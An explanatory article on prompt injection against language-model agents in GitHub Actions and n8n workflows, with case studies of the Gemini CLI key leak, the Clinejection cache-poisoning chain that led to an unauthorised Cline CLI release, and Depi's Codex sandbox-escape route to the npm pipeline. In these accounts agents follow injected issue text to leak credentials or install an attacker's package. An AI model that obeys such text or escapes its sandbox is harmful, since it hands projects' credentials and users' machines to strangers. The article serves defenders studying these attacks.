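# Security of language-model agents in automation platforms

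## How agents run inside automation platforms, and what each part is trusted with

An automation platform is a service that runs predefined steps when an event or a schedule triggers them. GitHub Actions and GitLab CI/CD do this for software projects, mostly to build, test and release code (continuous integration and continuous delivery, or CI/CD). n8n connects office and business systems such as mail, chat, databases and customer records. On each platform, somebody writes a workflow, a file or diagram that sets what triggers a run, which steps follow and what permissions they have.

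For most of their history these platforms ran fixed scripts. Many workflows now include a step that hands a task to a language-model agent, a model that can use tools such as a command line and that picks each action after seeing the result of the last one. A workflow with such a step is an agentic workflow. The model runs inside a harness, the software that loads its context, runs its tool calls and controls what it is permitted to do. Agents sort bug reports, review proposed code and move records between business systems. This work exposes them to untrusted text, which is any text the agent may read that someone without authority over the workflow can write. The agents' tools and credentials, however, belong to the project or company that runs the workflow.

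Running agents in GitHub workflows is common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on such workflows, reports a September 2026 GitHub code search that found about 30,300 workflow files referring to the Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made component for running its coding agent on GitHub. Another 2,200 referred to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These are counts of files, and one repository can hold several. Some files may be disused, and searching for the components' names misses workflows that start an agent's command-line program directly. A reference also doesn't show whether an outsider can reach the agent, which depends on the trigger and the rest of the file.

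### A GitHub Actions run from event to output

Suppose a public project wants a label on every new issue, which is a post on the project's page that reports a bug or requests a feature. The project's files and their history are stored in a repository. The run begins with an event, which GitHub defines as a specific activity in a repository that triggers a workflow run. Events include opening an issue, opening a pull request and pushing a commit. A run can also be started on a schedule, manually or by a request to GitHub's programming interface. GitHub attaches a record of what happened, which for an issue includes the title, the body and the author's name.

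GitHub then finds the workflow files that list this event. They are text files in the repository's `.github/workflows` directory. For an issue event, GitHub uses the version on the default branch, the project's main line of code, so only someone who can change that branch can change what the run does.

A workflow contains one or more jobs. Each job has its own runner, the machine or container that executes its steps, and jobs run in parallel unless the workflow file makes one wait for another. Steps within a job run in order. Each step is either a script or an action, a reusable component that somebody else may have published. The Claude Code Action is one such component. The maintainer adds a few lines to the workflow file and supplies a prompt and a key, and the action starts the agent on the runner.

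GitHub creates a workflow token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for each job so that the run can act on its repository. Depending on the permissions in the workflow file, a step can use the token to read files, add a label, post a comment or push a commit. The token expires when the job ends. Credentials for anything else come from secrets, which the platform stores and supplies to the workflow. A secret may be a publishing token for a package registry, a cloud login or the API key that the harness needs to call the model. Many secrets also work outside the run, from any computer, until someone revokes them.

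The issue's text enters the run through placeholders, as *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes. The workflow's author writes an expression that refers to, for example, the issue's title. At run time, GitHub substitutes the actual title into a script, an action's input or an environment variable (a named value that programs on the runner can read). In an agentic workflow, the stranger's text often goes into the prompt, alongside the maintainer's.

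A step can pass results to later steps or to another job, save files, or use the token to write to the repository. Whatever it prints goes into a log, which outsiders can read if the repository is public.

### The same parts in n8n

An n8n workflow is a diagram of connected boxes called nodes. A trigger node starts a run on a schedule or when something happens in a connected service. A webhook node gives the workflow a web address, and any system can start a run by sending a request to that address. Each later node takes the previous node's output records, does one thing with them, such as filtering them, looking something up or sending a message, and passes the result on.

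n8n stores credentials in encrypted form in its own database, and the person who builds the workflow picks one for each node that needs it. There is no counterpart to the workflow token. A node that reads a mailbox uses a stored login for that mailbox, and how far the login reaches is a matter for the mail provider and for whoever granted the access. Nor does n8n start a fresh machine for each run. The workflows of one installation normally share it, so a flaw in n8n itself can expose every account that its users have connected.

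The agent node holds a prompt and connects to a model and a set of tools. A tool can be another node with its own credential, so an agent that answers customers' email may also be able to use a database and a calendar. The builder can insert fields from earlier nodes into the prompt, much as a GitHub workflow author can insert an issue's title.

Much of the work on n8n and similar products is data synchronisation, which means copying or reconciling records between systems so that they agree. For example, a workflow may add a database row for each new support ticket, or update the billing system when an address changes in the sales system. A conventional synchronisation copies fields without interpreting their contents, but a workflow with an agent may use a model to judge whether two records describe the same customer, or to summarise a complaint before filing it. A sentence that a stranger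 typed into a web form may arrive two systems later as an ordinary company record, with nothing to show who wrote it.

### One trust domain for all the steps of a job

Programs share a trust domain when they can reach one another's data and credentials without a check. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the security design of its own agent product, states that everything in an action runs in the same trust domain by default. Tokens and keys are stored in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the runner's virtual machine can read. Steps also share a working directory, so one step can build a program and the next can test it.

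This arrangement made sense for fixed scripts, and GitHub defends it as "a feature for deterministic automation" because it gives broad access, lets authors combine components freely and performs well. A maintainer can read a script before merging it and know what it will do. If an early step logs in to a package registry and leaves a credential file on the disk, the compiler that runs next could open the file, but it isn't written to do so, and its extra access stays unused.

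An agent with a command line can use access that the workflow has but doesn't need. It decides at run time which files to open and which programs to start, based on what it has just read. A reviewer can tell from the workflow file what the agent is able to do, but not what it will do on a given issue. GitHub describes how an agent under an attacker's influence could search configuration files, login keys, the state of running processes and workflow logs for credentials, then upload them or encode them in a public comment. To limit this risk, GitHub's Agentic Workflows product runs the agent in its own container and checks its writes after it has finished.

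Even without that product, jobs are separated because each has its own runner. A maintainer can put the agent in a job that holds few credentials and leave the privileged work to another job. Any influence the stranger had over the agent still carries over into the value passed to the privileged job, so that job has to treat the value as untrusted.

### Forks and the two pull-request triggers

Outsiders propose changes to a project through a fork, which is their own copy of its repository. They edit the copy and open a pull request, which is a request to merge their changes into the original project. Maintainers like to have changes tested before they review them, which requires the platform to run a stranger's code.

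GitHub offers two triggers for this, with similar names but very different privileges. Under `pull_request`, it runs the workflow file from the pull request's merge commit, a trial combination of the change with the project. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this lets someone without write access control the workflow file when the pull request comes from a fork. GitHub therefore gives fork runs a read-only token, withholds other secrets and applies approval rules to prevent abuse of its computers. In private repositories, an administrator can choose to give fork runs write tokens and secrets. A pull request from a branch of the same repository gets the usual token and secrets because its author already has write access, according to RunsOn, a company that sells runners.

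A read-only token made it hard to automate simple chores, such as labelling or commenting on an outsider's pull request, so GitHub added the `pull_request_target` trigger, according to its *GitHub Actions improvements for fork and pull request workflows*. With this trigger, the workflow file comes from the project's default branch, and so does the code unless the workflow's author specifies otherwise. Because only the project's own code runs by default, GitHub gives the workflow secrets and a token with write access.

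The arrangement breaks when a `pull_request_target` run fetches the fork's code and builds it, which a maintainer may do to test a contribution that needs, for instance, a private package registry. The contributor's build script then runs with the project's credentials. Developers call this a "pwn request". Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, trace real compromises to the trigger. One put malicious releases of the Ultralytics package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, in December 2024. Another hit Trivy, a security scanner, and led in March 2026 to malicious releases of two more Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx.

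GitHub's condition for using `pull_request_target` safely is that the workflow only inspects the fork's code as data and never executes it. An ordinary labelling script meets this condition. So does an agent that reviews the code, since reading a file is not executing it, but the words in the file may still change what the agent does with the project's token. Isbarov and colleagues make the corresponding point that although the safer trigger, `pull_request`, keeps untrusted code away from privileges, the agent itself has privileges and can be steered by natural language. Agents also give maintainers a reason to pick the riskier trigger, because the harness needs a model API key, which is a secret, and a fork's `pull_request` run normally receives no secrets. `pull_request_target` is therefore the natural choice for a project that wants automatic review of every outside contribution.

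During 2026 GitHub narrowed these openings. On 18 June GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its checkout action, the component that fetches code onto the runner, which by default blocks the common unsafe fetches from forks. This protection covers only fetches made through that action, and an author can switch it off. On the same day GitHub (2026) announced rules that let organisations restrict who can start workflows and which events can trigger them. GitHub also scheduled a stronger default for 2 December 2026. According to its notice *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), public repositories would then block the `pull_request_target` trigger unless a policy explicitly allowed it, while private and internal repositories would be unaffected.

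The new defaults do not cover issue triage, although an organisation can use the rules announced in June to limit who starts such runs. Anyone can open an issue or write a comment on a public project, and both events start runs in the project's context. *Triggers and Privilege* (2026), a reference table of GitHub's triggers, lists both with a read/write token and access to secrets, and rates them high in risk alongside `pull_request_target`. The workflow file can reduce the token's permissions. But GitHub has a reduced-privilege event only for pull requests from forks, not for issues or comments from strangers, so the workflow's author or the organisation has to restrict these runs.

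### Prompt injection and script injection

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. Script injection is an older, related attack on these platforms. The two differ in what an attacker must write and what a defender can do.

Script injection begins when an author uses a placeholder to insert a comment's text directly into a shell script. GitHub substitutes the text before the shell starts, so the shell can't distinguish the author's text from the commenter's. If the comment contains valid shell code in a suitable place, the shell runs it. Fiedler and Larson describe an April 2026 attack on the Python package elementary-data that involved no language model. Code in a single pull request comment ran with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to add a harmful file to the code and mark a new release, which the project's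 automated release process then sent to PyPI.

The well-established fix is for the author to put the comment into an environment variable and have the script refer to the variable by name. The shell then treats the comment as a value, whatever characters it contains, because the shell's grammar has a place for text that it doesn't execute.

A model's prompt has no separate place for untrusted data. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who explains that everything a model reads ends up in one sequence of tokens, and that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. A developer can put markers around the issue text and tell the model to treat what lies between them as data. That may help, but the markers and the warning are themselves text in the same sequence. Wang and colleagues contrast script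 injection, which needs syntactic control over an interpreter, with attacks through an agent, which work by semantic influence. An attacker using an agent only needs to persuade the model with ordinary sentences.

A shell runs any valid code it is given, but a model may ignore an instruction in an issue. Isbarov and colleagues observe that the leading models increasingly resist instructions in the body of a pull request or issue. When an instruction does work, the attacker gains only what the agent's tools allow. An agent that can only return a word gives the attacker control of that word, while one with a command line on the runner can give the attacker nearly as much as script injection would.

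### The lethal trifecta, and an issue-triage workflow taken apart

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that tools put private data at risk when they give one agent access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send the data out. If any one of these is missing, an attacker has no private data to take, no way to direct the agent or no way to receive the data.

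Isbarov and colleagues apply the test to CI/CD agents and find all three properties together, since such an agent holds a repository token, reads contributions from strangers and posts public comments. They call the combination the precondition for prompt injection attacks, which goes further than Willison, whose claim is about data theft. An agent without access to private data can still do damage if it can write, for example by approving a harmful change, mislabeling a security report or flooding a project with pointless issues. GitHub gives the last example in its account of Agentic Workflows.

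The table below breaks down a simple triage workflow on a public repository. The workflow starts whenever anyone opens an issue. The agent has a command line and may read the repository, label the issue and post a comment. The workflow token can read the repository's contents and write to its issues, and the model API key is a stored secret. The workflow has no guard, meaning a check outside the model that controls who may start the agent or what its output may do.

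| Item | Who can write it | Who can read it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's instructions | People who can change the default branch | The agent and the public | They set the agent's task, and the model is supposed to follow them |
| Issue text | Anyone with a GitHub account | The agent and the public | By design nothing, since it is material to classify; in practice it can steer the agent |
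| Repository files | People with write access, and outsiders once a maintainer merges their changes | The agent and the public | They inform the agent's answer; a harness may load certain files as instructions |
| Tool results | The tool, and whoever wrote the page, file or earlier issue that the tool fetched | The agent, and often readers of the public log | They shape the agent's next action |
| Workflow token | GitHub, which issues it for the job | Steps that receive it and, in a shared trust domain, other processes on the runner | Reading the repository, and labelling, editing and commenting on issues, until the job ends |
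| Model API key | An administrator, who stores it as a secret | The harness and, in a shared trust domain, other processes on the runner | Model calls at the owner's expense, from anywhere, until someone revokes the key |

The maintainer's instructions and the issue text reach the model in the same prompt, although very different people can write them. The trust boundary, the point where data passes between parties with different authority and should be checked, lies between those two rows of the table. In this workflow, only the model's own judgment about which sentences to obey enforces that boundary. Tool results can also bring in untrusted text after the run has started. If the agent looks up an older issue to see whether the new one is a duplicate, it reads text written by another stranger, which a filter on the new issue's text would not have checked.

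Under Willison's test, the private data in this example is the two credentials, since the code is already public, and the untrusted content is the issue. The agent can send data out through the comment tool, so cutting the runner off from the internet would not be enough, because the agent could still post a key in a public comment on GitHub. A thief could use the workflow token only for the remaining minutes of the job, and only on this repository's issues and public code. The API key would continue to work after the run ends.

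A maintainer could redesign the workflow so that the agent has no command line or comment tool and returns only one label, which a later, fixed step checks against a short list before applying it. A stranger could still get the wrong label applied. The API key would remain on the runner because the harness needs it to call the model, but the agent would have no tool to read it and no channel to publish it. The agent would also be less useful, because it could no longer search the code for the cause of a bug or ask the reporter for a missing detail.

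## Issue triage: PromptPwnd and the unauthorised Cline release

In December 2025 the security company Aikido reported that well-known projects were running triage workflows much like this one. *PromptPwnd*, by its researcher Daelman, describes GitHub Actions and GitLab CI/CD workflows that insert the text of an issue, pull request or commit message straight into an agent's prompt. The agent has tools that can change the repository, and it runs where it can access secrets. This is a Prompt-to-Agent flaw, in which untrusted text reaches an agent's prompt and can steer how the agent uses its tools. Daelman also warns about workflows that put a model's answer into a later command, which Wang and colleagues call a Prompt-to-Script flaw.

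### The Gemini CLI demonstration

Aikido's example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, an open-source command-line coding agent. A workflow there used a Gemini model to triage new issues. It put each issue's title and body into environment variables, which stops script injection. But the prompt referred to those variables, and Daelman points out that the model still received text written by whoever opened the issue.

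The workflow run had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a workflow token that could write to issues and pull requests. Google had limited the agent to four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. The agent could still expose credentials, because it could read them from its environment and write them into an issue that anyone can see.

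Daelman tested the flaw on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. He submitted an ordinary-looking bug report containing hidden instructions. The model followed them and wrote the API key and the workflow token into the issue body. Daelman infers that the Google Cloud token could have leaked in the same way. He never accessed a valid Google credential, and he reports no theft by anyone else.

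Aikido reported the flaw through Google's reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities, and Google patched it within four days. Daelman does not describe the patch. Pillar Security later described how an issue could lead to full compromise of the same repository through its triage workflow. In the version it examined, the developers had deliberately withheld the workflow token from the agent's step because that step handled untrusted input. The attack therefore needed several more steps, but the job as a whole still had broad permissions. According to PolicyLayer's *Gemini CLI*, Google published an advisory on 24 April 2026 for two flaws that researchers at Pillar Security and Novee Security had disclosed. One of them let an attacker bypass the operator's list of permitted tools. GitHub rated the advisory 10.0, the highest possible severity, and Google released fixed versions of Gemini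 CLI and its GitHub action.

Aikido also claimed that the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Outsiders cannot check this, since Daelman neither names the companies nor explains how he counted them. He writes that only some workflows had confirmed exploit paths, and that some of the attacks would require a collaborator's permissions. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that Aikido was withholding some of its evidence while it worked with other Fortune 500 companies to address the flaw. That is a normal reason to withhold evidence, but it leaves unclear what Aikido meant by "affected". Aikido has published rules for searching workflow files for the pattern. A match suggests that outside text can reach a prompt, but someone must still check whether a stranger can start the run and what the agent could then do. The five companies may have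 had workflows that matched the pattern, but Aikido may not have shown that each one was exploitable.

By default, the Claude Code Action starts only for users with write access to the repository, but a workflow's author can remove this guard with one setting, which Daelman calls extremely dangerous. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start such a workflow could almost always extract a privileged workflow token, even if the agent fetched the issue with a tool instead of receiving it in the prompt. The Codex Action has a similar guard and also removes the agent's administrator rights by default. Daelman considers it vulnerable only if the author has disabled both protections.

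### Cline's triage workflow

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with more than five million installations. It is available as an extension for the VS Code editor and as a command-line program, Cline CLI, which developers install from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude triaged new issues. Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that the maintainers had opened the workflow to every GitHub user and given the agent access to a command line. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt.

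The maintainers had restricted the job in other ways. Its workflow token could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code. The security researcher Adnan Khan, who found the flaw in late December, notes in *Clinejection* (2026) that the only other secret directly exposed was the Anthropic API key. An attacker who controlled only this job could use the model at Cline's expense and vandalise issues.

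Khan tested the entry point in a mirror of the repository, with his own API key. He wrote an issue title that got the agent to install a software package he controlled. Installing a package can run its code immediately, so the model could not inspect the code first. The agent installed the package in every attempt.

### How a shared cache led to the release job

Software projects often depend on hundreds of other people's packages. To avoid downloading them for every build, a job can save them in the repository's cache under a label called a key. Cline's workflow computed its key from the operating system and the list of dependencies. A later job that uses the same key gets the saved files. In cache poisoning, a job with few privileges leaves a harmful file in the cache, and a job with more privileges later restores the file and uses it as if it were safe.

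GitHub lets all jobs that run on the default branch read from and write to a shared cache, whatever their permissions and even if the workflow file never mentions caching. Workflows triggered by an issue run on the default branch, so Cline's triage job shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. Willison (2026) traces the connection to a cache key that both workflows used. According to Khan, the attack did not depend on the shared key, because a job can write to the cache under any key.

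No job can overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub discards the least recently used entries when a cache outgrows its limit, so an attacker can fill the cache until the legitimate entry is discarded, then save another under its key. Khan argues that this became much easier on 20 November 2025, when GitHub began removing surplus entries immediately instead of once every 24 hours. GitHub (2025) announced the change as a way for projects to buy more than the free 10 GB of cache storage.

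The nightly release job ran at about 2 a.m. UTC. It restored the saved packages and then published using tokens for npm and two editor-extension marketplaces, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Code hidden in the restored files could therefore run with access to those tokens. The attacker only had to place code where the release job would load it, so the triage job needed no publishing credential of its own. The trust boundary between the two jobs failed at the cache because neither job checked who had written the cached files.

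Cline's production release workflow did not use the cache, but Khan explains that an attacker who stole the nightly tokens could still publish production releases. The marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same publisher. On npm, Cline used one package for both kinds of release, so a token for that package covered both.

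### The disclosure and the release of 17 February

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January and to the chief executive on 18 January, and emailed the company again on 7 February. The only response he records is an automated-looking message with a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the vulnerable workflows and started to replace its credentials.

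Cline replaced the marketplace tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. Rizwan writes that the team had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed the message on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier publishing token, but it had not revoked the exposed npm token. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* dates Cline's discovery of the mistake to 11 February, but Cline later told Khan that the exposed token was still active on 17 February.

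At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time that day, somebody used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI. It differed from the previous release, 2.2.3, only in its version number and an added installation step that also installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. The Cline program was byte-for-byte identical.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. An ordinary user account had published it, not the automated pipeline Cline had used for earlier releases, and the package lacked the usual cryptographic record of where and how it was built. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. Seven minutes later, about eight hours after version 2.3.0 was published, Cline marked that version as deprecated, according to the official advisory reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*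 (2026).

Likhith puts the downloads in that period at about 4,000. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* implies that each download was a separate developer's machine, but one machine can download a package repeatedly and many downloads go to automated build systems. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, or roughly 4,650 in an average eight hours, so the attacker seems to have reached only Cline's normal traffic. Some of those downloads did lead to installations. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a small but noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

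Security companies disagreed about the danger. Likhith describes OpenClaw as a powerful foothold for an attacker because it has access to files and a command line, and runs a background service that survives a restart. Plate found that the altered release neither installed nor started that service, and compares the attack to a prank. The advisory rates the severity as low, which is fair for the damage done, but a thief with the same token could have published a harmful version of Cline CLI itself. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a worse possibility, a backdoored editor extension that would update itself on millions of machines. That danger had probably passed by 17 February because Cline had replaced the marketplace tokens on 9 February, though anyone who stole them earlier could have used them until that date.

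Rizwan reports that Cline audited every release from 21 December to 17 February and found no other unauthorised version. Cline stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials and moved all npm publishing to short-lived credentials that the registry issues to an approved pipeline, so no permanent npm token remains to steal. Staff who replace a credential must now confirm that the old one no longer works by testing it. Cline admitted to Khan that its response time had been unacceptable and began setting up a formal process for handling vulnerability reports.

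### What the attacker is known to have done

Khan demonstrated only the first stage of the attack on Cline. He inferred the rest from Cline's workflow files and from his experience with a cache-poisoning tool he had written and used in other disclosures. He does not report poisoning Cline's real cache or obtaining its publishing tokens.

Someone other than Khan tried the attack on the real repository. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January, twelve days before Khan went public. An unknown account had forked Cline's repository twelve minutes before opening the issue. The issue's title used the same method as Khan's tests and pointed the agent to code in the new fork. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and opened and closed others over the next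 three days. Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test repository had been public, so the attacker could have copied the method from there.

Khan also noticed that several nightly release runs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of his tool. He concludes from this that somebody had probably poisoned Cline's cache. He calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it.

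| Stage | Researcher's demonstration | Evidence about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An issue makes the agent run a stranger's code | Succeeded in every attempt in a mirror repository | An outside account opened a suitable issue on the real repository; the script it relied on is lost |
| The triage job plants files in the shared cache | Argued from the workflow files, not tested on Cline | Nightly runs failed in a way that matches a known poisoning tool |
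| The nightly job gives up its publishing tokens | Argued from the workflow files, not tested on Cline | An anonymous correspondent claimed to hold working tokens |
| A stranger publishes a release | Not attempted | Somebody published version 2.3.0 with a valid npm token |

Only the last row's entry about the attacker is beyond dispute. Bargury states with high confidence that the account behind the January issue also stole the token and published the release. The method and dates are consistent with this, but the npm record shows only which Cline account the token belonged to, not who was using it. He also suspects that the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the added package was harmless and the same GitHub account had probed a New Relic test repository the day before.

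Rizwan explains how an attacker could have gone from the triage job to the tokens. He reports that a third party used the exposed npm token but does not say how that party obtained it. Other accounts say, with varying caution, that the attacker used this route. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the attacker "reportedly" exploited the workflow. The Hacker News calls the culprit unknown but says the attack chain Khan had described is "exactly what happened". The evidence makes that likely but does not show each step.

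### Whether prompt injection caused the release

If the attacker did enter through the January issue, as seems likely, prompt injection let a stranger run code in the triage job, and the shared cache let that job affect a release. Had the nightly job downloaded its packages afresh instead of using the cache, the attacker would still have obtained an API key and a token that could edit issues until the job ended, but no publishing token by this route. A script injection in the triage workflow would have given the same access to the cache without a language model.

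The release of version 2.3.0 on 17 February also depended on how Cline handled its credentials. The triage workflow had been gone for eight days, and the release was possible only because the stolen token still worked. Revoking the token on 9 February would have prevented this release, but it would not have stopped an attacker who stole the token at the beginning of February and published immediately.

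npm had offered a further safeguard. Plate infers from the package records that Cline had already enabled publishing through an approved pipeline with short-lived credentials, but had left publishing with long-lived tokens switched on. Had Cline switched it off, the attacker could not have used the stolen token, even after the mistake of 9 February. Code running inside the nightly job might still have been able to publish through the approved pipeline, so this measure would not have made the poisoned cache harmless.

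Cline's slow response was also a cause. The company had Khan's report for 27 days before the unknown account opened its first issue, and removing the triage workflow in that time would have closed this entry point.

Prompt injection still mattered because it made entry so easy. Khan observes that attackers previously reached such pipelines through code contributions, a compromised maintainer or a tampered build, but here anyone with a GitHub account could try by opening an issue. He recommends limiting a triage agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls its task requires. He also advises Cline to keep caches out of release jobs and to publish nightly versions under a separate name, with tokens that cannot publish the production version.

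## Issue labelling: from the Codex repository's issues to its release pipeline

OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public GitHub repository called openai/codex, and by the autumn of 2025 it was using Codex to label issues opened there. The workflow was stricter than Cline's. OpenAI split the work into two jobs, gave the agent's job no permission to change the repository, and asked the agent only for a list of labels. Even so, in May 2026 Wang and colleagues used a simplified version of this workflow as the main example in their study of injection flaws. Six months later Depi, a software security company, claimed that an attacker could have started from the same workflow and taken over the official Codex package on npm.

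### Who could start the agent, and what it held

A run started when anyone opened an issue, or when someone with permission to label issues added a special label to request another run. GitHub inserted the issue's title and body into the prompt, below OpenAI's instructions, and the Codex Action started the agent. The agent had a command line inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. It had to return its labels in a fixed format. A second job, on its own runner, then added each label to the issue.

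OpenAI's *Issue Labeler* workflow file, as edited on 17 February 2026, gives its two jobs different permissions. The agent's job has the secret API key for calling the model and a workflow token that can only read the repository. The labelling job can write to issues, but it runs no model and does not receive the API key.

OpenAI set the Codex Action to accept every GitHub user, which turned off its guard against users without write access. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, dating from no later than the beginning of November 2025, had already dropped the write-access requirement through a setting with a different name. In its guide, *Codex GitHub Action*, OpenAI advises users to prefer trusted events or explicit approvals to letting everyone run Codex.

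OpenAI had a practical reason to depart from this advice. Most issues on a public project come from people without write access, so a labeller that ran only for people with that access would miss most issues. A maintainer could approve each run, but that takes about as long as choosing the label. Such a workflow therefore has to rely on limiting what the agent can do once a stranger has started it.

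The file also contains a condition that lets the workflow run only in OpenAI's own repository. It does not check who opened the issue, though it could be mistaken for a security check. According to OpenAI's change history, a contributor added the condition in January 2026 because copies of the repository were wasting computing time on runs that failed without the API key. The same change applied to a sibling workflow that looked for duplicate issues, and Novee Security later reported a separate finding about that workflow.

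### Prompt-to-Agent and Prompt-to-Script in one issue

Wang and colleagues find two flaws in the labelling workflow. An issue can influence how the agent uses its tools (Prompt-to-Agent) and the agent's answer, which the second job acts on (Prompt-to-Script). A single harmless issue can illustrate both flaws.

Suppose a user wants Codex to offer another colour theme. OpenAI's instructions class such a request as an enhancement. Hoping for a quicker reply, the user argues at length that the missing theme is a defect. The argument leads the model to return the label "bug", and the second job applies it. The user has no permission to label issues in this repository, but the second job does, and it acts on an answer that the user has influenced. This is Prompt-to-Script. The agent did not have to use any tool, so the same thing could happen with a model that can only return text.

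The issue might also ask its reader to consult a particular document in the repository before choosing a label. If the agent opens that document with its command line, that is Prompt-to-Agent, because the user has influenced what the agent does with its tools. The influence occurs in the first job, before there is any answer to check, even if the agent then chooses the correct label. Reading a public document does no damage, but the model might also follow a more dangerous request. The sandbox and the job's credentials would then determine how much damage that request could do.

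A filter cannot fully solve the Prompt-to-Script problem here, because an issue's text is supposed to influence its label. An honest user may mistakenly argue for the wrong label, and a human maintainer might agree. The workflow's author therefore has to treat every answer from the model as partly written by whoever opened the issue, however well the model resists instructions.

The damage a bad answer can do depends on the step that receives it. OpenAI's second job handles each label as a value, so the shell does not run it as code. If a workflow instead inserts the answer directly into a script's text, a Prompt-to-Script flaw can become script injection, with the model producing the harmful text.

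### What a fixed list of labels would prevent

OpenAI's prompt lists 24 labels. Three describe the type of issue, and the agent is supposed to choose exactly one of them. Six name a product, and fifteen cover topics such as login problems or rate limits. Only the prompt restricts the agent to these labels. The required output format allows any number of strings with any content, and the second job tries to add every string it receives.

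Wang and colleagues do not count instructions in a prompt as a defence, and recommend that workflow authors check a model's output against a strict list before a later step uses it. In OpenAI's workflow, the second job could discard any label that is not one of the 24. The table shows what this check would achieve.

| What the issue's author might obtain | Effect of a fixed list |
|---|---|
| A label outside the 24, such as one that maintainers reserve for their own use | The check blocks it |
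| The wrong label from the list | None, because the label is valid |
| Conflicting labels, such as both "bug" and "enhancement" | None, unless the check also limits the number of labels of each type |
| Labels on somebody else's issue | None, though OpenAI prevents this separately by taking the issue number from GitHub's record of the event |
| An action by the agent, such as opening a file or running a program | None, because the agent acts before the check |

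Wrong labels are mostly a nuisance, but they can waste maintainers' time. In February 2026 OpenAI added a label for issues about its detection of cyber risks and its checks on trusted users. Anyone who could reliably get that label onto irrelevant issues could make the genuine ones hard to find.

Wang and colleagues describe an example workflow that Google published for its Gemini CLI Action, in which the model sorted several issues in one run. The workflow validated the labels, but it took the issue numbers from the model's answer without checking that they belonged to the issues it had submitted. The text of one issue could therefore cause the workflow to change the labels on an unrelated issue or pull request. Google updated the example after the researchers reported the problem.

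### Depi's route from an issue to the npm package

Depi's claim concerns the Prompt-to-Agent flaw, which a list of labels would not affect. On 11 November 2026, Depi researchers Worty and Madder (2026) wrote in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that they had gained control over the pipeline that publishes Codex to npm. They emphasise that the target was the real package, which developers download millions of times a month.

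Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a report for the Russian security news site SecurityLab, gives a more limited account of what Depi demonstrated. The attack begins with an issue that gets the agent to run commands. Those commands escape the sandbox and obtain credentials held by the runner's own software. The attacker uses the credentials to poison the repository's cache, as in Khan's account of Cline, so that a build workflow with more authority picks up a harmful file. Code running in that build prepares another run that has permission to publish, and a routine action by a maintainer triggers it. npm would then accept the attacker's version because it came from a pipeline OpenAI had approved.

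Depi carried out the early part of this chain in its own test environment. Antipov reports that Depi got Codex to run commands and extracted two tokens, the workflow token and an internal credential that the runner uses. Neither was in the agent's own environment, but the process controlling the job held both. OpenAI had given the workflow token read-only access, so it could not have been used to change the code or publish anything directly.

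Depi did not confirm that it had released a malicious version of Codex, and Antipov does not count the cache or publishing stages among those it demonstrated. The claim to have controlled the publishing pipeline is therefore partly inferred from how OpenAI's workflows fitted together. Researchers have good reason not to publish malware to millions of developers, but stopping there leaves open whether some detail of the real repository would have blocked the attack.

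One such detail is the sandbox mode. According to Antipov, OpenAI's public configuration used a read-only mode, while Depi tested the sandbox escape in a mode that lets the agent write to its working folder. Antipov concludes that the whole chain has not been proven against the original configuration. The February 2026 version of the workflow does not specify a sandbox mode and always loads the newest version of the Codex Action, so the mode in force, and whether Depi's test matched it, may have changed over time. Even read-only mode might not have protected the credentials. In its guide to the action, OpenAI warns users not to rely on a read-only setting alone to protect secrets.

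It is also unclear under what conditions Depi's cache stage worked. Antipov notes that in June 2026, some months after the Cline release, GitHub restricted cache writes by runs triggered by untrusted events, and that it extended its permission controls in September. Depi's cache stage may have worked before June and failed afterwards, or it may have depended on permissions that a particular workflow still had. The date of Depi's tests would help settle this, but Antipov does not give it.

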